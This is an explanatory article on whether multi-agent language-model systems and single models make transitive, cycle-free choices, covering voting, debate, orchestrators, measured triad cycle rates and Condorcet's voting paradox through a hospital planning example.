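# Preference consistency of multi-agent language-model systems under voting, debate and orchestration

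## What does it mean for a group of language models to have consistent preferences?

A multi-agent language-model system consists of several language models, or several copies of one model, and a procedure that combines their outputs into a single output. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that takes in text and generates text in reply. Each model or copy has its own instructions and its own record of the conversation, and is called an agent. Developers build such systems to answer exam questions, write code, screen emails for fraud and grade the work of other models. Much of this work involves choosing between options. The option the procedure produces is the system's choice, and it may differ from what any particular agent would have picked alone. Preference consistency concerns whether a system's choices are compatible with one another.

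Suppose a hospital has an ageing appointment system and three plans: build a new one in-house, buy a finished product, or patch the old one. The hospital asks a system of three models to compare the plans two at a time. The system returns build when the options are build and buy, buy when they are buy and patch, and patch when they are build and patch.

Each answer is a *group choice*, the option that the whole system returns from the set it is given. Each of the three might look sensible alone, but together they form a *preference cycle* in which the system chooses build over buy, buy over patch, and patch over build. No ranking of the plans agrees with all three answers, so the hospital still doesn't know which plan the system favours.

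In decision theory, the study of rational choice, preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, the chooser ranks one at least as high as the other. They are *transitive* if a chooser who chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. A *utility function* assigns a number to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. According to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a finite set of options has such a function exactly when the preferences over it are complete and transitive. The hospital example has no utility function because its preferences are not transitive. Build would need a higher number than buy, buy a higher one than patch, and patch a higher one than build, so build's number would have to exceed itself. A utility function of this basic kind represents only the order of the options, so 3, 2, 1 represents a ranking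 as well as 100, 2, 1 does.

If a group's preferences are simply its choices, and it has to choose between every pair of options, then its preferences are complete and the remaining requirement is transitivity. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, but one can count cycles in a group's choices without settling whether a group of language models makes judgements. Transitivity is a much weaker condition than the one *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) investigates, which is whether a set of language-model agents acts as though it were one agent pursuing a coherent goal.

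Three plans form three pairs, and two possible answers for each pair allow eight patterns. Six match the six possible rankings of the plans and two are cycles, so a system that flipped a fair coin for every pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. With more options, the *triad cycle rate* is the share of three-option sets whose pairwise choices form a cycle. Ten plans make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, so a system that cycles on six of those sets has a rate of 5%. Single models also produce cycles, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes for repeated comparisons. A majority vote can produce a cycle even when every voter's own ranking is transitive, as *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) demonstrates with a three-rater example.

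### What a cycle costs

The hospital needs one plan, so it might run a knockout, comparing two plans and then comparing the winner with the third. If it starts with build and buy, build wins the first round and then loses to patch. If it starts with buy and patch, the final winner is build, and if it starts with build and patch, the final winner is buy. The plan left out of the first comparison wins each time, so whoever sets the order picks the plan, perhaps without knowing it.

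A chooser with cyclic preferences can also lose money. Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a university job offer in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only a little salary, but prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is large. The candidate starts with A. The dean charges $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. This series of trades, called a *money pump*, leaves the candidate with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat it.

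A candidate who knows all three offers in advance can avoid this by reasoning backwards. Taking B would lead to paying again to swap B for A, leaving the candidate with A minus the fees. The candidate prefers C to that, so accepts C and stops there. Gustafsson answers with a version that puts the payment first. The dean offers to let the candidate keep A for a small fee. A candidate who refuses will be offered B, and one who also refuses B will be offered C. At the last step the candidate would take C over A, so refusing B leads to C. The candidate prefers B to C and would therefore take B, so refusing to pay leads to B. Because the candidate prefers A minus a small fee to B, the candidate pays, despite knowing everything the dean knows and being able to keep A for free by refusing all three offers.

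Many multi-agent systems would be vulnerable to the simple version. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies of debate between language models. In 94.7% of the approaches it catalogued, the agents worked with short-term memory, typically just the messages of the current debate. If such a system receives trade offers one at a time, in separate sessions, it handles each as though no other offer existed, as the first candidate does. The dependence on order is probably the bigger worry, though, unless the hospital gives its system a budget and lets it trade.

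Some philosophers deny that a cycle has to be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to Larry Temkin, among others, and illustrates it with a choice between three cars. Speed may matter most when comparing the first car with the second, safety when comparing the second with the third, and beauty when comparing the first with the third, so there is no reason to expect the three judgments to form a consistent ranking. The hospital's answers could be cyclic for the same reason, with control over data deciding one pair, reliability another and cost the last. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better than" means. If the comparison changes what matters about an option, the description of the option should include that change. Even if the cycle is not a mistake, the hospital can adopt only one plan, and the cycle does not determine which.

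### From several outputs to one choice

In the simplest design, *voting*, each model chooses between the two plans without seeing the others' choices, and a program counts the votes. With three voters and two plans, one plan always has a majority. Larger groups can tie, so the tie-breaking rule matters. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) presents a framework in which agents discuss a problem for three rounds, write their final answers and vote on them. After a tie, they discuss for another round and vote again. If they reach the round limit without a winner, the program takes the first agent's answer. This fallback guarantees completeness, but it lets the arbitrary order of the agents decide cases that voting leaves unresolved. The agents can also rank all the answers, approve several of them, or distribute up to 25 points, though with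 only two plans a ranking carries the same information as a single vote.

In *multi-agent debate*, every agent answers, reads the other agents' answers and reasons, and may then revise its own answer before any votes are counted. This usually takes several rounds. The agents wrote simultaneously in 47.0% of the approaches that Motger and colleagues catalogued and took turns in 42.4%. Turn-taking gives the first speaker an advantage, because early answers can anchor later ones.

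A debate also needs a rule for ending, which can be an ordinary vote, consensus or a judge's decision. In Kaesberg's version of consensus, each agent in turn agrees or disagrees with the previous answer, and the discussion stops once half, two-thirds or all of the agents agree, depending on the setting. Kaesberg's judge is an agent that took no part in the discussion. It reads the debaters' final answers and writes its own, so it can return a plan that most of the debaters rejected.

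An *orchestrator* splits a task into parts, assigns them to worker agents and composes the final output from their results. For the hospital, one worker might estimate the cost of building, a second check the vendor's record, and a third list the faults of the old system. The orchestrator reads the three reports and chooses a plan. The workers may never have compared two plans, so it is unclear whether they have preferences for the system to combine. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) sorts the structures of multi-agent systems into centralised, decentralised and hybrid, and an orchestrator with workers is centralised.

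Some systems have a central agent, or representative, even though every member answers the same question. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) includes sample instructions for such a representative, such as "gather and integrate the perspectives of all agents to form one final conclusion". This leaves the representative to decide how to integrate a two-to-one split.

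*An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) surveys 52 early multi-agent systems, most from 2023. In 23 of them, a designated agent (in one case a small group of agents) makes the decision, under a title such as leader, commander, judge or planner. Another 13 use plurality voting, a category in which the survey includes absolute majority and unanimous consensus. One maximises a score that comes from outside the group, and the remaining 15 have no group decision or do not specify one. A single agent or small group therefore decides in about 62% of the 37 systems with an identifiable method. The survey calls this arrangement dictatorial, a term from social choice theory, although many of these deciders consult the other agents first.

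The newer figures cover debate only. Motger and colleagues found that the debaters decided collectively in 52.3% of 151 approaches and a judge decided in 39.1%. Another 4.0% were hybrids, in which a judge usually decides only if the debaters fail to reach a collective decision, and 4.6% used some other method. Of the 97 approaches with a formal decision rule, 46.4% used a majority vote and 20.6% used consensus.

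The two surveys don't show a move away from single deciders. Motger and colleagues left out systems whose agents merely carry out separate subtasks, which are the systems that suit an orchestrator best. Their searches also ended in July 2025, so the count doesn't cover systems built since. They also report that in 81.5% of the approaches, all the agents in a debate ran on the same underlying model. This matters for preferences because the "three models" are then three copies of one model, and their disagreements come from chance variation in the output or from different instructions.

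### Consistent, correct, and whose?

If the hospital's system always returned the plan whose name comes first in the alphabet, it would choose build over buy, buy over patch, and build over patch. Its choices would never form a cycle, on these plans or any others. They would be *consistent*, because they fit one ranking, but not necessarily *accurate*, or right, because the system would use no information about appointment software.

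Accuracy does not guarantee consistency either. A system could pick the best of four plans every time and still have cyclic preferences among the other three, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Researchers have mostly tested groups of models on questions with an answer key, which measures accuracy. Zhao and colleagues gave groups of ten copies of GPT-4 the MMLU exam, a multiple-choice test across many subjects. A ballot drawn at random from the group was right 75.6% of the time, and a plurality vote of the whole group was right 82.5% of the time. These scores don't show how often the group's preferences form a cycle. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that exam questions are an imperfect test of group decisions, and suggest a benchmark for how well a decision represents the members' preferences.

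*Influence*, meaning whose ranking the system expresses, is also separate. If one of the hospital's three models makes every decision and the other two are ignored, the system has that model's preferences, including any cycles. If those preferences are transitive, calling the group consistent is accurate but misleading, because both of the other models could have chosen the opposite plan in every pair.

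Giving one agent the final decision does not settle who has influence, since that agent may rely heavily on its advisers. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the ballots shown to the deciding agent with random ones. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on MMLU fell to 39.5%, compared with 69.7% for the ballot of a single agent that had consulted no others. The random ballots led the decider to wrong answers on questions that the same model would often have got right alone.

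A system's consistency can be compared with that of its members by giving every pair from a set of options to the system and to each member working alone, then computing their triad cycle rates. The members' rates may differ, so a "lower" rate for the system could mean lower than their average or lower than the lowest member's rate, which is a harder standard. Whether the system's rate is higher or lower than its members' is an open question, as no published study appears to have made the comparison directly.

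## How consistent are the choices of a single model?

Published triad cycle rates for single models range from below 1% to above 20%. Weaker models tend to have higher rates, but much of the spread comes from what researchers asked the models to compare and how they combined several replies into one choice.

### From replies to utilities

Researchers usually test which of two options a model prefers with a *forced choice*, a prompt that describes both options, labels them A and B, and tells the model to reply with a single letter. A single reply is weak evidence because the output is partly random. The model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word), and a program draws one of them. Many models also lean towards the first option or a particular letter. Researchers therefore ask each question several times, in both orders, and record how often the model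 chooses each option.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" about pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They usually ran each prompt ten times. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which would take many queries to cover, they started with a random selection of pairs and fitted a utility function to the replies. They then picked new pairs whose fitted utilities were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, asked about those, and fitted the function again.

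The function is *Thurstonian*, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who published the idea in 1927. Each option x has an average utility, μx, and a variance, σx², which measures how much that utility fluctuates between replies. When the model compares x and y, it behaves as though it drew a utility for each from a bell curve and picked the option with the higher draw. The probability that it chooses x is

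P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ turns a number into the share of a standard bell curve that lies below it, so Φ(0) is 50%.

Suppose the hospital's three plans have average utilities of 1.0 for build, 0.4 for buy and −0.2 for patch, each with a variance of 0.5. The difference between build and buy is 0.6, and the square root of their summed variances is 1, so the model chooses build over buy with probability Φ(0.6), about 73%. It chooses buy over patch at the same rate, and build over patch 88% of the time, because that difference is 1.2. In practice, a computer works backwards from the observed percentages, searching for the averages and variances that come closest to reproducing them.

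This imaginary model has a consistent ranking, with build first and patch last. But if the hospital asks it about each pair once, the three replies will form a cycle about 13% of the time, because some replies go against the ranking. If the hospital asks about each pair a hundred times and uses the more frequent answer, cycles almost disappear. A cycle rate therefore means little unless we know how many replies were used to determine each choice.

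How well the utilities fit a model's choices is another measure of consistency. Mazeika and colleagues held back some comparisons, fitted the utilities to the rest, and checked how often the option with the higher utility was the one the model chose more often. High accuracy means that a single list of numbers can predict the held-back choices, which would be impossible if cycles were common. High accuracy doesn't show that the choices are sensible, or that the list exists anywhere inside the model.

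### Fewer cycles in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each model, they drew random sets of three outcomes and estimated the probability of a cycle in its preferences. This probability fell steeply as the models' scores on the MMLU exam rose and was below 1% for the largest models. The larger models also chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately.

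The utilities stayed much the same, at least for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, when the team translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, or put long, unrelated programming text before the question. They also carried over, though less completely, to questions without a list of options. When asked which painting to save from a burning museum, for instance, the largest models named the one with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

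When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was labelled A. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering A is how the model expresses indifference when the format doesn't allow a tie. They average the two orders, which turns such a pair into a 50–50 split and makes the utilities fit better across a wide range of models. This interpretation is convincing for the car, but a real multi-agent system will often present each pair only once, in one order, so the label will decide the choice when the model is indifferent.

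All 23 models date from 2024 or earlier, and many of the random comparisons must have been easy, such as a kayak against an asteroid. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) used options that are much harder to separate, which psychologists had designed to test transitivity in people. In one set of five gambles, the first pays $5.00 with a chance of 7 in 24, the second pays $4.75 with a chance of 8 in 24, and each later gamble has slightly better odds and a slightly smaller prize. These small steps can lead a chooser into the same kind of cycle as Gustafsson's three job offers.

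Song and colleagues presented five such sets to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices. They calculated how much more probable the replies were under each of two transitive patterns than under a pattern with no restrictions, rather than counting cycles. The first pattern, *weak stochastic transitivity*, requires that if A wins at least half the time against B, and B at least half the time against C, then A also wins at least half the time against C. In the second, a *mixture of rankings*, the model draws a complete ranking at random from a fixed distribution before each reply and answers according to it.

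Of the 600 tests, 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against the mixture and one against weak stochastic transitivity. Seven of the 11 came from one version, Llama 3 8B Instruct. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions, and none from the base versions. Six of the 11 came from prompts that used dollar signs and percentages, although the gambles were the same in every format.

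A model can get a record that looks this good without having preferences, because Song and colleagues also pooled the two orders. A model that always answered "Gamble 1" would therefore score 50% on every pair, which satisfies both transitive patterns. This may partly explain the clean record of the base versions.

### Close calls

Researchers often use one language model as a *judge* to grade the answers of others, which requires many close comparisons. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took answers from AlpacaEval, a set of instructions that developers use to compare chatbots. They picked three chatbots at a time and had the judge compare each pair of answers to the same instruction, twice in each order.

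GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were intransitive on 3.98% of instructions when the three chatbots being compared were far apart in quality (GPT-4o, Qwen 1.5 72B and Mistral 7B), and on 8.45% when all three were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments were intransitive on between 21% and 23% of instructions for every trio, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't tell the answers apart, so that biases such as the order of presentation decided most comparisons.

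A triad cycle rate therefore depends on both the model and the set of options. The hospital's three plans are all serious candidates, so a rate from closely matched answers is probably a better guide to them than one from random states of the world. Both judges are old, so their percentages may not hold for newer models, but there is no obvious reason why a stronger model would be as consistent on close comparisons as on distant ones.

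Averaging also removed the cycles when Xu and colleagues combined the judge's verdicts over all the instructions into one overall win rate for each pair among 20 chatbots. A few cycles came back when they used a single call in a random order for each comparison. The result is reassuring for someone who only wants to know which chatbot is best overall, but not for the hospital, which has one decision to make and nothing to average it with.

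An older result for GPT-4o is reported as a share of problems rather than triads, which makes its rates look much higher than the other figures. When the model compared ten answers to the same problem, pair by pair, its choices contained at least one cycle in 64% of problems from HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and in 38% of problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Ten answers form 120 triads. If each triad independently had a 1% chance of being a cycle, about 70% of problems would contain at least one (1 − 0.99^120). By the same calculation, 64% corresponds to a triad rate of roughly 0.9%, and 38% to roughly 0.4%.

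Triads aren't quite independent, because they share pairs. If a model ranks ten answers consistently except that it prefers the fifth to the first, each of the three answers between them forms a cycle with those two. Because cycles cluster in this way, more problems have no cycles at a given triad rate than the calculation suggests, so GPT-4o's triad rates were probably somewhat higher than 0.9% and 0.4%. A model can still have a triad rate near 1% and contradict itself somewhere on most problems with ten options.

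### Newer models and moral choices

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five newer models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Each prompt described two situations that violated different principles and asked which was morally worse. There were seven principles, including loyalty, fairness and care for other people's physical safety, which made 21 pairs. Each model compared every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

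They read the probability that each model assigned to "1" and to "2" as the first token of its reply, rather than estimating it by repeated sampling. Any cycle that remains therefore comes from the probabilities themselves, not from random sampling. This method works only with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and only for models whose developers reveal the probabilities, which excluded Anthropic's Claude.

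In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers all fitted one ranking of the seven principles. This is a strict test, because a set fails if even one of its 35 triads is a cycle. A model choosing at random would pass about once in 400 attempts. If triads were independent, a cycle rate of 1.5% would make 40% of the sets fail. The true average rate is probably higher, because cycles cluster in the same sets. The models also differed widely. GPT-5.2 passed in 10 of its 12 sets, while Llama 4 still had 11 intransitive triads out of 35 after the team averaged its 12 sets, more than random choices would produce on average.

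The rankings were also often weak. Only 8 of the 60 sets met a stricter test, which required the model to favour the higher-ranked principle in every pair with a probability of at least 90%. Six of those eight came from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek V3.2 had a single ranking in 9 of its 12 sets but met the stricter test in none.

Reversing the order of the two situations changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. At one severity level, Grok's probabilities put physical harm first among the seven wrongs in one order and sixth in the other, and most of the remaining ranking also reversed. A strong preference for the first position could cause this. If a model always picks the first situation, and the experimenter always shows the principles in the same sequence, with fairness before loyalty, loyalty before authority and so on, its answers will form a perfect ranking that flips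 when the experimenter reverses the sequence. So transitive choices in a single order may reflect only the layout of the prompts.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a single ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm first and disloyalty last. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, averaging produced a consistent ranking that matched none of their rankings in the individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues averaged only over two orders of the same question, which is much milder than averaging over different situations. Even so, their figure of less than 1% was calculated after averaging, and the model's answers in a single pass through the same questions might well be less consistent.

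All these experiments offer two options at a time, so they test only part of consistency. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) includes the condition that the odds of choosing A over B should stay the same when a third option, worse than both, is added. A model whose pairwise choices are all transitive could still violate this condition, for example by switching between build and buy when a worse third plan is added.

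### One ranking or several?

The inconsistency described so far could be noise around one ranking, as in the imaginary model with its 13% of cycles. Aviral Chawla, William Thompson and Jean-Gabriel Young argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that such noise is not enough to explain models' choices. They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 7 and 35 billion parameters. The models did four tasks with 50 items each: choosing which of two cities has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and which of two pedestrians a runaway car should sacrifice. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about self-driving cars. Each model compared every pair repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

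Their test uses *strong stochastic transitivity*. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The hospital figures above satisfy it, since build beats patch 88% of the time and the other two rates are 73%. Build scores further above patch than buy does, so with the same amount of noise it should beat patch at least as often. This holds for any *random utility model* in which each option has a fixed score, independent noise of the same kind disturbs every score, and the higher total wins, whether or not the noise follows a bell curve.

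Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by average win rate, or *Borda count*. For each set of three items, they compared the top item's win rate over the bottom one with the larger of the other two rates, top over middle and middle over bottom. They recorded how far the first rate fell short, or zero if it didn't, and averaged this over all the sets. To estimate how much shortfall would occur by chance, they fitted a rule in which the win rate depends only on the gap between two items' Borda counts, and used it to simulate 1,000 sets of replies.

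In nearly all combinations of model and task, the real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones. It was still too large when each wording and order was analysed separately, so averaging over prompts hadn't created it. The size of the excess varied enormously. It was a negligible 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, and about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. In one clear example of inconsistency, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

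Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with independent, identical noise can explain the data. This doesn't rule out a single ranking with noise that differs between options. In the Thurstonian function of Mazeika and colleagues, each option has its own variance, so strong stochastic transitivity can fail even with a single ranking. If build has an average utility of 2 and a variance of 8, buy has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, and patch has an average of −1 and a variance of 1, then build beats buy 63% of the time and buy beats patch 92% of the time, but build beats patch only 84% of the time because its utility varies so much. The average shortfall can't distinguish this effect from a real conflict between rankings. The example of the athlete, the executive and the old woman is stronger evidence of a conflict, since unequal variances can't turn the more frequent answers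 into a cycle.

Chawla and colleagues propose using several noisy rankings instead of one. They build on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each option i a score θi and sets the probability of choosing i over j at e^θi / (e^θi + e^θj). A score difference of 0.6 gives a probability of about 65%. The model is much like the Thurstonian function with the same variance for every option. Their *mixture* version has up to five lists of scores, each with a weight. It treats each reply as though the language model picked one list at random, according to the weights, and then compared the two options' scores on it. Each list also has a probability that the choice is a fair coin flip regardless of the scores, because language models sometimes reply that they can't decide and are choosing at random.

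The *effective number of rankings* measures how many lists matter, given their weights. If πk is the weight of list k, it is exp(−Σ πk ln πk), which equals 1 when one list has all the weight and 2 when two lists share it equally. For the human answers from the Moral Machine, the method gives three lists with 59%, 26% and 15% of the weight, so the effective number is 2.57. The first list protects children and pregnant women, and the second protects doctors and executives. The table gives the figures Chawla and colleagues report for the seven models, with a dagger where the fitting procedure converged poorly.

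| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64† | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97† | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49† | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |

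Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking for the moral dilemmas, close to the largest of the three human rankings, but about three for jokes. Qwen 3.6 35B is slightly larger but has nearly three rankings for the moral dilemmas, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern. Writing out reasoning before answering doesn't guarantee a single ranking either, since DeepSeek-R1 14B does this and has the most rankings in the table.

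On the factual tasks, the extra rankings look more like persistent mistakes than competing values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. Two of DeepSeek-R1's lists, with a combined weight of 41%, rank it third among the 50 cities, and the list with the most weight ranks it 41st. A model that compares the hospital's plans could be inconsistent because it weighs cost against control differently from one reply to the next, or because it has two incompatible beliefs about the vendor.

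The best evidence for the mixture is that it predicts comparisons it wasn't fitted to. Chawla and colleagues held back a fifth of the pairs at a time, and in most cases the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. The method still gave OLMo 3 7B an effective number of 4.86 rankings on city populations, so a high number doesn't always come with better predictions.

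The estimates are also less reliable near the top of the range. The method allows at most five rankings, so DeepSeek-R1 14B's estimate of 4.89 on moral dilemmas is close to the maximum. When Chawla and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, it recovered five known rankings less accurately than it recovered smaller numbers of them. It is safer to say that the model follows several rankings on moral dilemmas than that it follows five.

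The mixture doesn't explain why OLMo 3 7B is inconsistent on half-lives. Its excess shortfall was about 8 percentage points, among the five largest of the 28 combinations, yet the method found only one ranking. Correlated noise is one possible cause. If the utilities of two similar options rise and fall together, the replies can look as though they came from several rankings, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish correlated noise from a mixture of rankings.

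They also say only that the models behave *as if* they had several rankings. Nobody has found these rankings inside a model. Mazeika and colleagues found that a simple statistical tool could predict an outcome's fitted utility from a model's internal activity, more accurately in larger models, but they looked for only one utility per outcome, so they couldn't have found several.

All seven models are small by current standards, and the results for larger models fit the mixture less well. Wasson and colleagues tested whether their 60 sets of choices could come from any mixture of rankings. Any ranking that puts build above buy and buy above patch also puts build above patch, so in a mixture of rankings P(build over buy) + P(buy over patch) − P(build over patch) can't exceed 1. This condition is different from checking whether the more frequent answers form a cycle. Probabilities of 60%, 60%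 and 40% meet it despite forming a cycle, while 100%, 100% and 50% violate it without forming one. With seven options there are further conditions of this kind, and only 13 of the 60 sets met them all.

Every set of probabilities that Chawla and colleagues' mixture can generate would pass this test, so adding more lists wouldn't make it fit the other 47 sets. But the test is strict for confident models. Probabilities of 99%, 99% and 97% fail it, though few people would call those choices confused. Song and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings usually best described the Llama models' choices between gambles. The evidence that many models depart from a single clean ranking is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular account of what they do instead.

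A single model's inconsistency matters for multi-agent systems. When three copies of GPT-OSS 20B vote on a moral dilemma, each copy may answer as if from a different preference ranking, so they can disagree much as three people would, even though they are the same program with the same instructions. GPT-OSS 20B also has no single ranking for the vote to preserve or distort. One can compare the group's choice with one reply from a single copy or with the majority of a hundred replies, but that majority is already the result of a vote.

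## When does voting remove preference cycles, and when does it create them?

A vote among language models can lower or raise the triad cycle rate, depending on why the voters' answers differ. If the voters share one ranking and sometimes answer against it by chance, the majority's answers form cycles less often than the individual voters' answers do. If the voters have different rankings, the majority's answers can form cycles that no voter would produce alone.

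### Chance errors cancel

Suppose every voter ranks the hospital's plans in the same order: build, buy, patch. Each time a voter compares two plans, its answer contradicts this ranking with probability q, independently of all other answers.

A voter's three answers can form a cycle in two ways. It can follow the ranking on build against buy and on buy against patch, but then choose patch over build, which has probability (1 − q)²q. Or it can go against the ranking on those first two pairs and follow it on the third, which has probability q²(1 − q). Adding the two gives

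(1 − q)²q + q²(1 − q) = q(1 − q)[(1 − q) + q] = q(1 − q)

With q = 0.2, the triad cycle rate is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. With q = 0.5, it is 25%, the same as if a coin flip decided each pairwise preference.

A majority vote among three voters goes against the ranking on a pair when at least two of them do, which has probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³, or 10.4% when q is 0.2. The majority's errors on different pairs are also independent, so the same cycle-rate formula gives 0.104 × 0.896, or 9.3%. With nine voters, the majority goes against the ranking on 2.0% of pairs and has a cycle rate of 1.9%.

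Real error rates differ between pairs, as they did for the imaginary model with a 13% cycle rate. Majority voting among three copies of that model would lower the cycle rate to 5.7%, and voting among nine copies would lower it to 0.6%.

Voting helps much less when the options are nearly equal. If q is 0.45, one voter produces cycles 24.8% of the time, and a majority vote of nine still produces them 23.5% of the time. Single models are least consistent on close comparisons, so a small vote helps least with the comparisons for which the hospital most needs it. The calculation also assumes that voters make independent errors, but copies of one model may not.

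The Marquis de Condorcet proved a similar result about accuracy in 1785. His *jury theorem*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents it, assumes that each voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right about a yes-or-no question, and that the votes are independent given the truth. A majority is then right more often than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, the majority's accuracy falls towards zero instead.

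The cycle rate falls in both cases, because q(1 − q) is the same at q = 0.2 and q = 0.8. Nine voters who each got 80% of the comparisons wrong would produce a cycle only 1.9% of the time, and would usually return the correct ranking in reverse order.

### Disagreement creates cycles

Condorcet also found that majorities can be cyclic when every voter is perfectly consistent. Suppose the hospital's three models rank the plans like this:

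| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | build | buy | patch |
| Model 2 | buy | patch | build |
| Model 3 | patch | build | buy |

Models 1 and 3 choose build over buy, models 1 and 2 choose buy over patch, and models 2 and 3 choose patch over build. Each result is a two-to-one vote, and together they form the cycle that the hospital received at the start. Three models that are each consistent could therefore have produced those answers.

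Asking each model more often makes majority cycles more common here. If each model answers against its own ranking 20% of the time, its cycle rate is 16% and the majority's is 37%. If each model instead answers every question nine times and votes for its more frequent answer, its cycle rate drops to 1.9%, but the majority's rises to 89%. As the number of replies grows, each model's cycle rate approaches zero and the majority's approaches 100%.

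Most combinations of rankings don't produce a cycle. Three voters can each have any of six rankings, which makes 216 combinations. A majority cycle occurs only when the voters have the three rankings in the table, one each, or the reverse of those three. There are six ways to assign each set to the voters, so 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6%) produce a cycle. If rankings are random, this share rises towards a limit of 8.8% as the number of voters grows.

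Cycles become more likely as the number of options grows. In simulations with 25 voters and random rankings, the share of cases in which no option beat all the others was 8.4% with three options, 24.2% with five and 47.5% with ten. The expected triad cycle rate doesn't depend on the number of options. A voter that ranks ten options at random also ranks any three of them at random, so three such voters always have an expected rate of 5.6%. That is lower than the 16% for a single voter with q = 0.2, but much higher than the rate below 1% that Mazeika and colleagues estimated for their largest models. If several models that consistent had unrelated rankings, voting would produce group preferences less consistent than each model's own.

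Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, treated people who compare a language model's replies as voters. A developer who wants to represent their majority preferences with a single score for each reply can do so only if those preferences contain no cycle. With three or more voters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of replies increases.

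Their result covers random rankings and also the *Luce model*, in which replies have different weights and those with larger weights tend to rank higher. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the chance that some reply beats all the others still falls towards zero as the number of replies grows. With three voters, it falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that number. The bounds matter because they force many replies to have nearly equal weights as more are added. The hospital has only three plans, and their weights may be far apart, so the result may not apply there.

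Large human elections contain few cycles. A database of 189 ranked elections in the United States between 2004 and 2022 contained one cycle, in a 2021 race for the Minneapolis City Council. Among 883 three-candidate contests extracted from ballots of the Electoral Reform Society, each with at least 350 voters, 0.7% were cyclic. A tally of 37 studies found cycles in 25 of 265 elections, or 9.4%, but that rate may be too high because researchers are more likely to report an election that has a cycle.

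Voting produces cycles more often in small groups. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found cycles in 17% of its non-political polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300. Multi-agent systems usually have few voters, so they resemble the smallest polls more than a city election. However, the 17% is a share of polls, some of which may have had many options, so it isn't the rate at which sets of three options form cycles.

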